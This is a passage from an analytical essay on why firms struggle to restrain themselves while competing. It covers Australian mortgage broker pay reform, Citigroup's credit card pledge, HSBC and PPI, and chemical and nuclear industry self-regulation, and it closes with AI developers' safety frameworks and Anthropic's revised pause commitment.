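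The model differs from the banks' situation in two ways. One team wins the whole race, whereas Commonwealth Bank would still have had its branches if it had lost every broker. But the model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for all the teams, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. A team that cuts corners therefore endangers itself, while broker commissions mainly harmed borrowers. Even so, the teams in the model sometimes race towards disaster, though real AI developers may or may not resemble them.

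The model also has each team choose its level of safety only once. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead treats the race as a long series of steps. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes games of this kind, in which a team can follow precautions at each step or skip them to move faster, and the chance of a disaster grows with the number of times the winner has skipped them. A team can also fall behind during the race and react to it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human participants, attributes unsafe choices to falling behind.

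*To regulate or not* reports more hopeful results for long races. In a race of a million steps, teams that always skip precautions become rare if they are likely enough to be found out or to cause a disaster. This remains true when all the teams share the damage. Adding teams that take precautions only under certain conditions does not change the outcome much either. But a larger group is more likely to include at least one team that always skips precautions, and that team then wins the race.

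## What the new rules changed and what they left in place

In 2020 Australia's Parliament passed a law on mortgage broker pay that binds every lender, so no lender has to change how it pays brokers before its competitors do. But the larger lenders had already agreed to give up nearly all of what the law bans. They still pay brokers both upfront and trail commissions, which rise with the size of the loan.

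### The banks' own reviewer

Stephen Sedgwick, who was reviewing pay for the banks' trade association, recommended something close to Comyn's flat fee in the same week Commonwealth Bank had planned to announce it. In *Retail Banking Remuneration Review Report*, dated 19 April, Sedgwick (2017) wanted banks to stop linking brokers' pay directly to loan size by 2020. He preferred a fee paid by the lender, either flat or based on the complexity of the borrower's circumstances. He opposed making borrowers pay because he wanted broking to remain viable. He also thought brokers' average pay per loan need not change much, whereas Commonwealth Bank's plan would have cut it by 65 per cent.

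All four big banks promised to implement the report, according to MPA's *All four majors to implement recommendations of the Sedgwick Review*. Comyn later testified that he had dropped his plan because nobody would follow, yet that week his three main rivals publicly committed to a report that favoured a similar fee. He may still have been right about them, since Sedgwick had given them until 2020 and George Frazis, who ran Westpac's consumer bank, was already warning that the changes might need legislation. The head of one brokers' association dismissed the review as cover for banks trying to avoid a royal commission.

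Sedgwick told each bank to act regardless of what its competitors did, but he doubted that banks would act alone on broker pay. Suppose one bank pays brokers $2,000 for a simple loan and $4,000 for a complicated one, while its rivals pay about $3,000 for either. Brokers then have a reason to send that bank their complicated loans and send the simple ones elsewhere. Similarly, a bank that switched to a flat fee while its rivals still paid more for larger loans would attract small loans and lose large ones.

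Some banks had said they couldn't change broker pay without risking market share. Money Management's *Banks defy FOFA approach for mortgage brokers* quotes his reply, in a January 2017 paper, that this unwillingness might itself suggest that pay affected what brokers did. If brokers ignored commissions when choosing a lender, a bank could cut commissions without losing market share. A bank that feared being the first to cut them must therefore have believed that brokers had a conflict of interest.

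The banks changed their own staff's pay much more than they changed brokers' pay. In *Retail Remuneration Review* (February 2019), Sedgwick reported that direct links between sales and bonuses had "all but gone" for the branch staff he had reviewed, a year ahead of his deadline. He called the changes to broker pay "modest". The same banks had promised both changes and were under the same public pressure. But a broker who dislikes a bank's new pay terms can send the next customer to a competitor, while a bank employee can't.

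Evidence from Britain had also made the change for staff look less risky. The consulting firm Mercer surveyed 16 British banks for Sedgwick's first report and heard that removing sales from staff assessments had not noticeably hurt business. The answers came from the banks' own personnel departments, most of which thought it was too early to be sure. Comyn gave the commission a gloomier account of Britain, saying that borrowers there had moved to brokers.

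Sedgwick based his good marks on the banks' written policies and did not test systematically whether branches followed them. Almost half the banks still used some form of leaderboard to show staff or team performance, and employees told him that some managers turned team targets back into individual ones.

### What lenders and brokers agreed

The lenders handled broker pay through the Combined Industry Forum, which first met in June 2017 and included lenders, brokers, aggregators, their trade associations and a consumer representative. NAB's head of broker partnerships chaired it, and the deputy chair was a director of Connective, the broker group that later asked whether there was any problem to fix. One of the Forum's founding principles was not to "unfairly disadvantage any part of the value chain", which made it unlikely to propose a large cut in brokers' pay.

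The Combined Industry Forum's *Improving Customer Outcomes* (December 2017) set out changes for lenders and brokers. Lenders would end volume bonuses and extra commission during sales campaigns, pay commission only on money the borrower drew down and used, and spend no more than $350 per person on entertaining brokers at any one event. Brokers would tell customers which lenders they had used most in the past year.

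This last change dealt with an abuse of offset accounts, which come with many Australian home loans. The borrower pays no interest on the part of the loan equal to the money in the account. A broker could arrange a $600,000 loan for someone who needed $500,000, leave the rest in the offset account and collect commission on the full amount. At the average upfront rate UBS reported, the unused $100,000 earned the broker about $540. Under the new rule the broker earned no commission on the unused money, but still earned the $540 by persuading the same customer to buy a house that cost $100,000 more.

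Hayne called the changes limited because they removed the reward for lending people more than they would use, but not the reward for encouraging them to borrow more than they needed. He was also unimpressed by the "customer first" duty the Forum was considering, because it seemed to cover only conflicts of interest between broker and customer. A broker who earns the same from two loans and carelessly recommends the worse one might not breach that duty, but would probably breach a duty to act in the customer's best interests.

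The Forum had considered a flat fee from the lender and rejected it, fearing that brokers would choose customers with simple needs and might split loans to collect more fees. Commonwealth Bank had already proposed tying the fee to the property to address the second problem. The first is more serious, although a higher fee for complicated cases, as Sedgwick suggested, would reduce it. The Forum also objected that a flat fee had no connection with the "economic value" the broker produced. That is true for the lender, which usually earns more from a bigger loan, but it is also why a percentage commission gives the broker the same interest in a bigger loan as the lender has. The Forum evaluated all the alternatives using a schedule from a submission by the brokers' main trade association.

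### Whether competition law stood in the way

The banks had reason to be cautious, because rivals can break competition law by agreeing on what to pay a supplier. Sedgwick warned that collusion between banks might be illegal "even in pursuit of beneficial change". He thought brokers' pay would remain essentially commission-based unless somebody created a legally safe way for banks to explore alternatives.

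The Forum brought independent lawyers to its meetings. Its report stated that there was no agreement beyond what it expressly set out, and the members were to make the changes through their separate contracts. The report also noted that agreeing on a standard commission rate might raise competition law problems, but its objections to the flat fee did not include any legal obstacle.

The banks could have acted together lawfully with permission from the ACCC, the competition regulator, which can authorise an agreement between competitors if the benefit to the public outweighs the harm. In April 2017 Anna Bligh, the head of the banks' trade association, said it would talk to the ACCC as appropriate, particularly about payments to brokers. The banks do not appear to have applied for permission to change those payments together. Nearly two years after Bligh's statement, Sedgwick was still suggesting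 that someone approach ASIC and the ACCC to set up a suitable arrangement.

The banks did apply to the ACCC on other subjects. In May 2019 their association asked to add several of Hayne's recommendations to the industry's code of practice (Australian Banking Association, *Statement regarding ACCC and the Banking Code of Practice*, 2019). The ACCC agreed six months later. The changes included banning default interest on distressed farm loans and ending certain fees for customers with concession cards (Australian Banking Association, *Royal Commission code changes given ACCC authorisation*, 2019). The regulator was therefore willing to let banks agree on some of their charges.

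An application in 2023 met more resistance. The four big banks and Macquarie wanted to share the cost of checking whether aggregators had proper compliance systems, and the ACCC at first proposed to refuse. It approved the plan with conditions in April 2024, almost a year after the banks applied (ACCC, 2024).

A joint cut in broker pay would surely have met more resistance than either of these. The code changes cost the banks money and helped their customers, whereas a flat fee across the market would have saved the banks money, and the ACCC would have wanted to know how much of the saving would reach borrowers. So the law ruled out a private deal and made a public one slow and uncertain. But the banks never tried for a public deal, and Westpac and NAB opposed changing broker pay in late 2018, so the law was not much to blame for the lack of one.

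### Hayne's remedy

Hayne went further than Sedgwick or the Forum by recommending that borrowers pay their brokers. Lenders would have about 12 to 18 months to stop paying trail commission on new loans, then a similar period to stop paying brokers any other commission. Brokers would keep the trail from existing loans, and the market would determine whether new fees were flat, hourly or a share of the loan.

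He also wanted a law requiring brokers to act in the best interests of the borrower, with financial penalties for those who did not. Borrowers already believed brokers did this, and he thought the law should match what they expected.

The brokers' supporters argued that Parliament should pass the duty and wait to see how it worked. Hayne answered that Parliament had already tried this with financial advisers, who had been under such a duty for years. The commission had repeatedly heard of advisers settling for what was good enough for the client and better for themselves. Hayne cited research by Sunita Sah, a specialist in conflicts of interest, to argue that a sense of duty often fails to overcome a bias people don't know they have. For example, a broker may sincerely think that a family should buy the bigger house.

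A duty is also harder to enforce than a ban on commissions. To prove that a broker breached the duty, a regulator has to work out what the borrower needed and which other loans were available at the time, whereas payment records are enough to prove that a lender paid a banned commission.

The main objection to Hayne's plan was that borrowers would stop using brokers if they had to pay them. The Combined Industry Forum told the Productivity Commission in 2018 that a fee would put brokers at a disadvantage to bank branches, which charged none, and would hurt small lenders that had no branches. It also shared ANZ's worry about people with small loans.

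Hayne thought borrowers would pay for a service they valued, especially if they could add the fee to the loan. A fee of $2,310, borrowed at 4 per cent over 30 years, adds about $11 a month. He suggested that banks might have to charge their direct customers too, as in the Netherlands. A working group led by Treasury would watch the effects and make adjustments. In *Banking on the ACCC* (2019), the law firm Mallesons expected that the competition regulator might have to monitor the banks' new fees.

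Sedgwick worried that some borrowers would avoid the fee even when a broker's help was worth more than it cost. Hayne's best evidence against this was the Netherlands, where by his account the trade had continued since 2013 without serious harm, and brokers offered both hourly rates and flat fees. But Sedgwick had pointed out in 2017 that Dutch brokers give wider financial advice than most Australian ones, so customers may have been readier to pay them. The Dutch example makes it hard to argue that borrower-paid fees would destroy broking, but brokers there had needed time to win back their market share, so Australian brokers still had reason to fear a few bad years.

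### The retreat of 2019

The government published Hayne's report on 4 February 2019 and responded the same day. Josh Frydenberg, by then Treasurer, accepted the best interests duty and promised to ban trail commissions on new loans from July 2020. He put off any decision on upfront commissions for three years.

Brokers were ready to fight, and their main trade association was already running a website in December 2018, "Your Broker Behind You", cited in Hayne's report, to promote what brokers did for customers. The Forum had counted more than 16,000 brokers, over 100 for each member of the House of Representatives. They had local businesses to lose and hundreds of thousands of customers to talk to. Borrowers stood to gain more in total, but most did not know what their broker earned, and few would change their vote over it.

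Frydenberg dropped the ban on 12 March, five weeks after promising it. He said the government did not want to weaken competition in home lending, and promised a review of both kinds of commission in 2022. A federal election was due by May. The opposition Labor Party had also decided against making borrowers pay.

Small lenders depended on brokers to bring them loans, so concern for those lenders was a respectable reason to hesitate. But it is a weak argument for trail commission, because small lenders could have paid brokers upfront. The timing suggests that the election mattered at least as much as this concern.

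Politicians seem to have had a first-mover problem too, because a party that attacked commissions alone could lose the votes of brokers, and perhaps of their customers, to the other party. A law would have removed the banks' fear of moving first, but someone had to take that political risk to pass it. ASIC had avoided this problem when it banned flex commissions, because it could make that rule itself. Sedgwick had urged ASIC to consider using similar powers on broker pay if the industry failed to act, though nobody knew whether those powers would cover it.

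Treasury consulted on the new rules in the second half of 2019. The consumer organisation CHOICE and six other groups strongly supported a best interests duty for mortgage brokers but said broking needed "wholesale reform" (*Mortgage broker best interests duty and remuneration reforms*, 2019). Parliament passed the duty in February 2020, and it took effect on 1 January 2021, six months late because of the pandemic. Brokers must now act in the borrower's best interests and put those interests ahead of their own when the two conflict.

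The accompanying pay rules look much like the Forum's 2017 package. They ban volume bonuses and campaign commissions and tie the upfront commission to the money the borrower actually uses. Lenders can claw back commission for only two years, and brokers may not pass that cost on to the customer. The rules kept upfront and trail commissions. The government cancelled the promised review in 2022, so nobody officially examined whether the duty had been enough.

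Turning a voluntary standard into law still had some value. Four of the banks that Sedgwick assessed in 2019 did not belong to the Forum, although only three of them used brokers. Any member could also have brought back volume bonuses to win business, and its rivals might have felt they had to follow. The law prevented this. But it applied to payments that lenders had already given up together, and left in place the ones that Comyn had been afraid to cut on his own.

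### The record since

Parliament was firmer about the grandfathered commissions on investments and other financial products. A 2019 law ended them from January 2021, including at firms that had not followed Westpac's early example. Advisers had lost the right to such commissions on new products years before, so fewer people were left to defend them. In December 2020 Parliament also empowered ASIC to make particular promises in an industry code enforceable, with penalties for firms that break them.

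Compensation for bad advice, and for advice that customers paid for but never received, grew far beyond the early estimates. In 2018, the estimate for the undelivered advice alone was about $850 million. By the end of 2022, according to ASIC, six large institutions had paid or offered customers $4.7 billion for both. ASIC's pressure helped to secure this money, but most of it was a refund, which Hayne did not consider a deterrent.

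Large penalties have followed, but misconduct has continued. In September 2025 ANZ agreed to pay $240 million over a series of failures that ASIC had investigated. The bank admitted that it had acted unconscionably in managing a government bond sale, had not answered hundreds of customers who asked for help with their debts, and had failed to refund fees charged to thousands of customers who had died. Seven years earlier, the commission had heard about fees charged to dead customers. Refunding those fees promptly would not have lost ANZ any customers to rivals, and the law already applied to every bank. The bank needed to check its own records, and the regulator needed to catch the failure sooner.

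Parliament also questions the banks regularly. The House Standing Committee on Economics has held hearings with the four big banks for nearly a decade, starting before the royal commission. It called them again on 18 and 19 November 2025, two months after ANZ's settlement, and their responses to Hayne were still on the agenda. Members of parliament can embarrass a chief executive at a hearing, but the committee can't fine a bank or change what it pays brokers.

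Brokers have prospered under the new law. Their share of home loans rose from just over half in 2017 to about three quarters by 2025, according to their trade association. Borrowers may trust brokers more now that the law requires their loyalty, or may like a service that costs nothing directly. The growth doesn't show whether brokers' advice has improved, because a broker paid by the lender can be popular and still recommend too large a loan. Because of the growth, a typical lender relies on brokers for more of its business than it did when Comyn gave up his plan, so a lender that cut their commission on its own would put more of that business at risk.

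## Other industries that tried to restrain themselves

Matt Comyn dropped his flat fee before announcing it, so nobody found out how much business Commonwealth Bank would have lost by moving first. Some firms in other countries did move first. Citigroup gave up part of its power to raise credit card rates in 2007, and HSBC stopped selling a lucrative type of insurance in its British branches at the end of that year. American chemical companies and nuclear plant operators instead tried to restrain themselves as whole industries, and the nuclear operators seem to have done it much better.

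### Citigroup's promise to cardholders

American credit card contracts used to let the bank raise a customer's interest rate "any time for any reason". Under a related practice, *universal default*, a bank raised the rate of a customer who had fallen behind on a debt to someone else. The new rate could apply to money the customer had already borrowed. *Unfair Credit Card Practices and the Need for a Legislative Remedy* (Levin, 2008) described how these powers affected people who paid on time. Bank of America raised Bonnie Rushing's rate from 8 to 23 per cent, apparently because her credit score had dropped after she opened two shop cards. On a debt of US$3,500, that increase would cost US$525 a year.

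In March 2007 Citigroup's card business, Citi, said it would end both practices. It promised not to raise a customer's rates or fees until the card expired, typically after two years, unless the customer paid late, went over the credit limit or bounced a cheque. Rates linked to the prime rate, a benchmark for bank lending, would still move with it.

No law required Citigroup to stop using universal default, but Congress was threatening to pass one. American Banker's *Citigroup to Stop Using Universal Default* reports that Christopher Dodd, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, had held a hearing that January and told card companies to curb their practices or face legislation. A week after announcing the change, Citi presented it in testimony and conceded that it understood why customers would question universal default.

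Citi hoped that ending universal default would win it customers. In April 2008 John Carey, the card unit's chief administrative officer, told a congressional panel that the bank had expected people to "vote with their feet" and was disappointed with the results so far. Consumerist's *Citigroup May Reinstate Universal Default* (2008), which quotes Carey, says most customers did not recognise the benefit, partly because they struggled to understand the fine print in different banks' offers. Consumerist also doubted that Citi had promoted the change hard enough. Advertising restraint also reminds customers of the earlier practice. One of Citi's own marketing people had told Consumerist's editor that advertising the end of universal default was like "telling people you stopped beating your wife".

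Citi's rivals made comparison even harder. American Banker's *'Unfair' Repricing Policies May Be Poised to Make Comeback* reported that almost every large card issuer denied practising universal default. But Bank of America defined the practice as raising rates without notice or a chance to opt out, so it could still reprice accounts like Rushing's. HSBC's American business would not raise a rate "solely" because a customer had defaulted elsewhere, but might do so if the customer's overall risk had changed. A cardholder would have needed to read these definitions closely to see that Citi was offering something different.

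JPMorgan Chase did go further. It said it had abandoned universal default in 2005, before Citi, and in November 2007 it stopped raising rates when credit scores fell. Levin's Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rate increases for customers who had kept to their agreements, so Chase may have been responding to that rather than following Citi's example.

Citi's promise lasted about 20 months. As Westrich pointed out in *Card Sharks*, the bank announced higher rates for 20 per cent of its card customers on 14 November 2008, weeks after taking $25 billion in federal aid. Consumerist's *20% Of Citigroup Cardholders Can Expect Rate Increases For 2009* (2008) put the increase at two to three percentage points for people who had not had one in two years. Both Consumerist and Common Dreams (2009) called it a broken promise. The promise had always allowed increases when a card came up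 for renewal, so some of these may have been within its terms. Customers also had until the end of January to refuse the new rate, but the big card issuers had told Levin's subcommittee that 90 per cent of customers offered an opt-out from a rate increase did not take it.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to competition. The promise cost Citi revenue from riskier customers, though the amount was unclear, according to Electronic Payments International's *US credit card issuer Citi may reverse a pledge*. Citigroup also needed money after writing off $40 billion in a year, mostly because of bad mortgages. A healthier bank might have kept the promise, as Shleifer's argument about comfortable profits would predict.

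The threat of regulation may also have backfired. By mid-2008 federal regulators had proposed to allow rate increases only for customers at least 30 days late, and only on new debts. Consumerist suggested that this gave Citi a reason to raise rates before the limit took effect. A card issuer that does so may be able to keep charging the higher rate afterwards. ANZ had stopped paying flex commissions ahead of a ban, but stopping early gives a bank no advantage that outlasts the ban.

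Commonwealth Bank had feared that brokers would leave, whereas Citi gained hardly any customers. Levitin (2009), in *Written Testimony of Adam J. Levitin*, attributed this to card issuers competing on the figures that customers noticed, such as introductory rates of zero per cent and frequent-flyer miles, and recovering the money later through penalty rates and fees. An issuer that advertised its full price would have looked expensive beside them. Here the person choosing the card was also the person it could harm, which should have favoured restraint. But that helps only if customers can see the harm when choosing, and those best able to understand the small print may also have been the least likely to miss a payment.

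Levin told the House of Representatives that a law was necessary partly so that card companies "willing to do the right thing" would not be at a competitive disadvantage. Capital One's chairman, Richard Fairbank, told American Banker that the proposed federal rules could level the playing field, though they would cost his company money in the near term. In 2009, Congress passed the CARD Act, which banned "any time, any reason" increases, as PYMNTS's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* describes. Schorer notes that most of the act's provisions took full effect in February 2010. It therefore took Congress about three years from Dodd's warning to put a rule in place for every issuer, and Citi's promise had covered barely half of that time.

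### HSBC and payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) was the British equivalent of CreditCard Plus. *FSA fines two UK firms in major TCF crackdown* called it the most lucrative form of insurance in Britain and reported that it could add £3,000 to the cost of a £7,500 loan. HSBC had been a major seller, but according to Insurance Times, it announced in December 2007 that it would stop selling PPI in its branches because of rising complaints.

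HSBC had other reasons to act, although this looks like a large bank giving up easy money while its rivals carried on. The following month the Financial Services Authority (2008), then Britain's conduct regulator, fined HSBC's subsidiary HFC £1,085,000 over PPI sales between January 2005 and May 2007. HFC had sold the insurance to 163,000 customers without proper advice, so the fine came to less than £7 per customer. The fine could hardly have worried HSBC, but the bank probably knew by December that the regulator had found fault with its subsidiary. The FCA's *History of payment protection insurance (PPI) regulation* shows that pressure was building across the industry. In 2007 the regulator visited 150 firms, sent staff or agents to pose as customers 114 times, found serious failings and increased its fines.

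HSBC's withdrawal was also only partial. Anker (2010), in *Lloyds Banking Group scraps PPI sales*, listed it among the banks that had stopped selling PPI on many products but not all. Lloyds stopped selling PPI altogether in July 2010, and BBC News' *Lloyds stops selling payment protection insurance* called it the first bank to do so.

It is also unclear whether HSBC was the first to leave any part of the market. The Competition Commission, which investigated PPI for the British government, found that the lender Nationwide had stopped selling it with personal loans in August 2007, four months before HSBC's announcement. Nationwide brought it back in September 2008 and dropped it again in March 2009. These dates are consistent with Nationwide finding it costly to hold out and trying again once others were leaving, but they are equally consistent with Nationwide merely replacing one product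 with another.

Other banks followed within about a year. Abbey stopped selling loan PPI in its branches in November 2008. Royal Bank of Scotland ended *single-premium* policies on personal loans that December. Customers paid the whole price of these policies at the start, usually by borrowing it. Insurance Age's *Banks halt single premium PPI sales as Biba calls for FSA action* reports that five banks in all agreed to end these policies on unsecured loans before the Competition Commission finished its work, and that the regulator urged other firms to copy them. The banks were following one another, but they also all expected a rule to be imposed.

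Leaving PPI early was probably easier than cutting broker pay because, as with CreditCard Plus, few customers would have changed banks over it. Rivals could have used their PPI income to advertise cheaper loans, but this risk was probably not severe, since HSBC does not seem to have brought PPI back to its branches.

### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The industry's polls found that few people distinguished one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. A company that cleaned up its own plants could therefore do little to improve its reputation, because the public would still judge it by the worst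 firm in the industry.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) notes that the association developed the programme while Congress was considering changes to the Clean Air Act, and that the resulting law on chemical accidents required much the same things.

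The codes required certain practices but set no targets for results. For example, each company had to reduce its waste continually but could choose by how much. Companies assessed their own progress once a year and sent the results to the association, signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but never did so in the programme's first decade.

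King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether self-regulation worked without formal penalties. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using the emissions that plants had to report to the federal government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size normally emitted in its branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that amount. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

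The companies that joined were larger and better known than the rest, as one would expect of firms with the most reputation to lose. (King and Lenox measured how well known a company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name.) But members also polluted more than other firms of the same size and type. A heavy polluter could gain more from the programme's advice and from having a respectable label.

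After joining Responsible Care, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, a stricter test that relied only on firms that joined or left during the period. They found no evidence in either test that the programme improved members' performance, though their results don't establish that it made it worse.

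The industry as a whole did cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and they fell faster after 1990. Non-members accounted for the acceleration, while members continued to improve at about their earlier rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than other firms and so looked dirtier by comparison, although this would matter less in the stricter test.

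Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points to three familiar reasons a firm might sign a code and then do little about it: bad performers join to hide among good ones, members cut corners when nobody is checking, and firms benefit from the industry's better reputation without helping to earn it. A shared code can make the hiding easier. Before Responsible Care, an outsider could learn something from how each company responded to public anger, but afterwards all the members could point to the same code. The association had trouble punishing anyone because competition law often limits the penalties that rivals can impose on one another. Competition law also made Australian lenders nervous about agreeing on broker pay.

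Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that the industry initially resisted the findings, then changed the programme by appointing new leaders, bringing in outside verification and creating a way to discipline members. King, Lenox and Ann Terlaak later found that members had become more likely to have management systems that were reducing their toxic waste. This is some of the best evidence that checking and punishment matter, because the industry and its public image stayed broadly the same while the rules changed. The evidence is weaker, however, because it comes from the researchers whose advice the industry had taken.

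### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the American companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) says they did so on the recommendation of President Carter's panel on the accident. But Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* says the companies' chief executives formed it before the panel published its final report. They may have known what the panel would recommend, but they acted without waiting for an order.

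INPO sends each plant teams that include experienced staff from other companies. The industry helps to write the standards, but INPO decides what they are. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and in response a review by senior executives gave it more authority. According to slides for CSIS, a research institute in Washington, INPO can take a plant's bad performance to more and more senior people, up to the company's board. Its pressure can lead to a change of management or even a shutdown. The plant's rating also affects what its owner pays for insurance.

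Insurance also ties the nuclear companies together. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, plant owners share part of the cost of a serious accident at any one plant. Devanney, a critic of the federal regulator, argues that this is why the industry acted so quickly, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to buy insurance. Devanney's blog is a partisan source, but the shared cost does give nuclear companies a financial incentive to prevent accidents at each other's plants. Chemical companies suffered mainly reputational damage from a competitor's accident.

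INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can close them. King and Lenox call the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase they take from Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but by the time of their article it had twice shown the NRC an assessment because a plant would not improve. In one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

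The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could easily have left plant inspections to the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that the NRC had access to INPO's evaluations, but it found no evidence that the NRC used them in place of its own inspections. However, the NRC sometimes did not send out a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry.

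Rees considered INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Plants did become safer and more reliable after 1979, but the NRC tightened its own supervision in the same years, so we can't be sure how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Nuclear operators also had less to fear from restraint than most firms, because government regulation limited competition between them. A company that closed a reactor for repairs lost money but did not usually lose its customers to another operator. INPO is therefore good evidence that an industry can police itself, but much weaker evidence that companies competing for customers can do so.

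### What separated success from failure

The table compares INPO with Responsible Care as it was when King and Lenox studied it.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 | 27, in an NRC document |
| Who checked them | Each member checked itself | Visiting inspectors |
| Did one firm's failure hurt the others? | Yes, through reputation | Yes, through reputation and accident costs |
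| Penalties | Expulsion, never used | Pressure on boards, higher insurance costs |
| Regulator enforcing the standards | None | The NRC, in reserve |
| Competition between members | Ordinary | Limited by regulation |

With only two programmes that differ in so many ways, nobody can tell which difference decided the outcome. It is easier to see from these cases which conditions are not enough by themselves.

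Both industries had a shared reputation, so that cannot explain why INPO worked better. It does help explain why such programmes start. Nash found that trade associations had imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public thought unsafe or untrustworthy. Similarly, according to the description of INPO published by the NRC, all nuclear utilities recognised that what any one of them did affected them all. But a trade body can repair a reputation through advertising as well as better conduct, and advertising is usually cheaper.

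Australia has only four big banks, but their forum with the brokers kept the commissions that Hayne objected to. A small membership should still help, because each firm can watch the others and has a larger stake in the result. Small lenders could also refuse to take part, which suggests counting everyone who could profit from refusing, not just the leading firms. Responsible Care had the same weakness, since most chemical companies never joined.

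It also matters who can see a failure. Chemical plants had to publish their emissions, yet King and Lenox still needed a large statistical study to find out which firms polluted heavily for their size. INPO's reports are secret, but experienced engineers write them and a regulator can read them. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) describes a system in which anyone working in aviation can report a hazard anonymously and without punishment, so that analysts can look for warning signs before there is an accident. Such reports help the industry learn, but people would stop making them if they were used to punish firms. An industry that wants both candour and discipline probably has to keep its reporting system separate from its system for punishing firms.

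The main evidence for real penalties comes from the chemical industry, where members seem to have improved after the association began to verify and discipline them. King and Lenox proposed that "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a firm and don't compete with it, should impose the penalties. These outsiders need not work for the government. The American film industry, for example, leaves its age ratings to an independent board.

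But governments were applying pressure in all of these cases. Citi made its promise while senators were threatening a law, and HSBC cut back on PPI while its regulator was fining lenders. So even the two firms that acted on their own do not show what firms would do if they expected no regulation. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the White House commission on the disaster considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told reporters that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, not replace it.

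The nuclear industry may soon provide a harder test of self-restraint. The NRC and INPO still work closely together and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). But the White House wants to quadruple nuclear power by 2050, and the NRC is moving staff from oversight to licensing. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that the NRC also plans fewer inspections of power plants, on the grounds that the industry's own safety culture is extremely robust. That culture developed under NRC inspection, so its past strength is a poor guide to how it will hold up with fewer inspections.

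## What AI developers have promised and done while watching their rivals

The companies that train the most capable AI models began much as the chemical companies in Responsible Care did, by writing their own codes and grading their own progress. Many of them publish a *safety framework*, a policy on which risks the company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches set danger levels. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also published what they might do if a rival is less careful. Commonwealth Bank had similar thoughts about broker commissions but shared them only in emails and a confidential letter.

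### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then promises. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic had "committed to pause" both development and deployment, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it kept its promise "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

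People have since disagreed about whether the promise applied if rivals carried on. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader noted that an early explanation of if-then promises relied mainly on government action and discussed escape clauses. Another thought it would be odd to read a promise to delay "if needed" as a promise to delay only if everyone else did. Anthropic's own account supports the second reader. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 describes its 2023 commitment as one made "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

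Anthropic acted on it in May 2025, when it introduced its third level of safeguards. These were meant to stop people with fairly modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, and included software that screens users' questions and the model's answers. The company applied the safeguards even though it wasn't sure that its models had reached the danger level. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had managed this alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but gave no figure.

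The promise was easier to keep because Anthropic could edit it. In March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new danger level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May, the same month it introduced the stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal one. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users misusing a model, and that few employees could steal one. That reasoning about the risk is fair, but a standard does not constrain a company much if the company can rewrite it in the month it has to meet it.

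### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a new one that dropped the promise to pause. The new policy has two parts. One lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The other recommends stronger precautions for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

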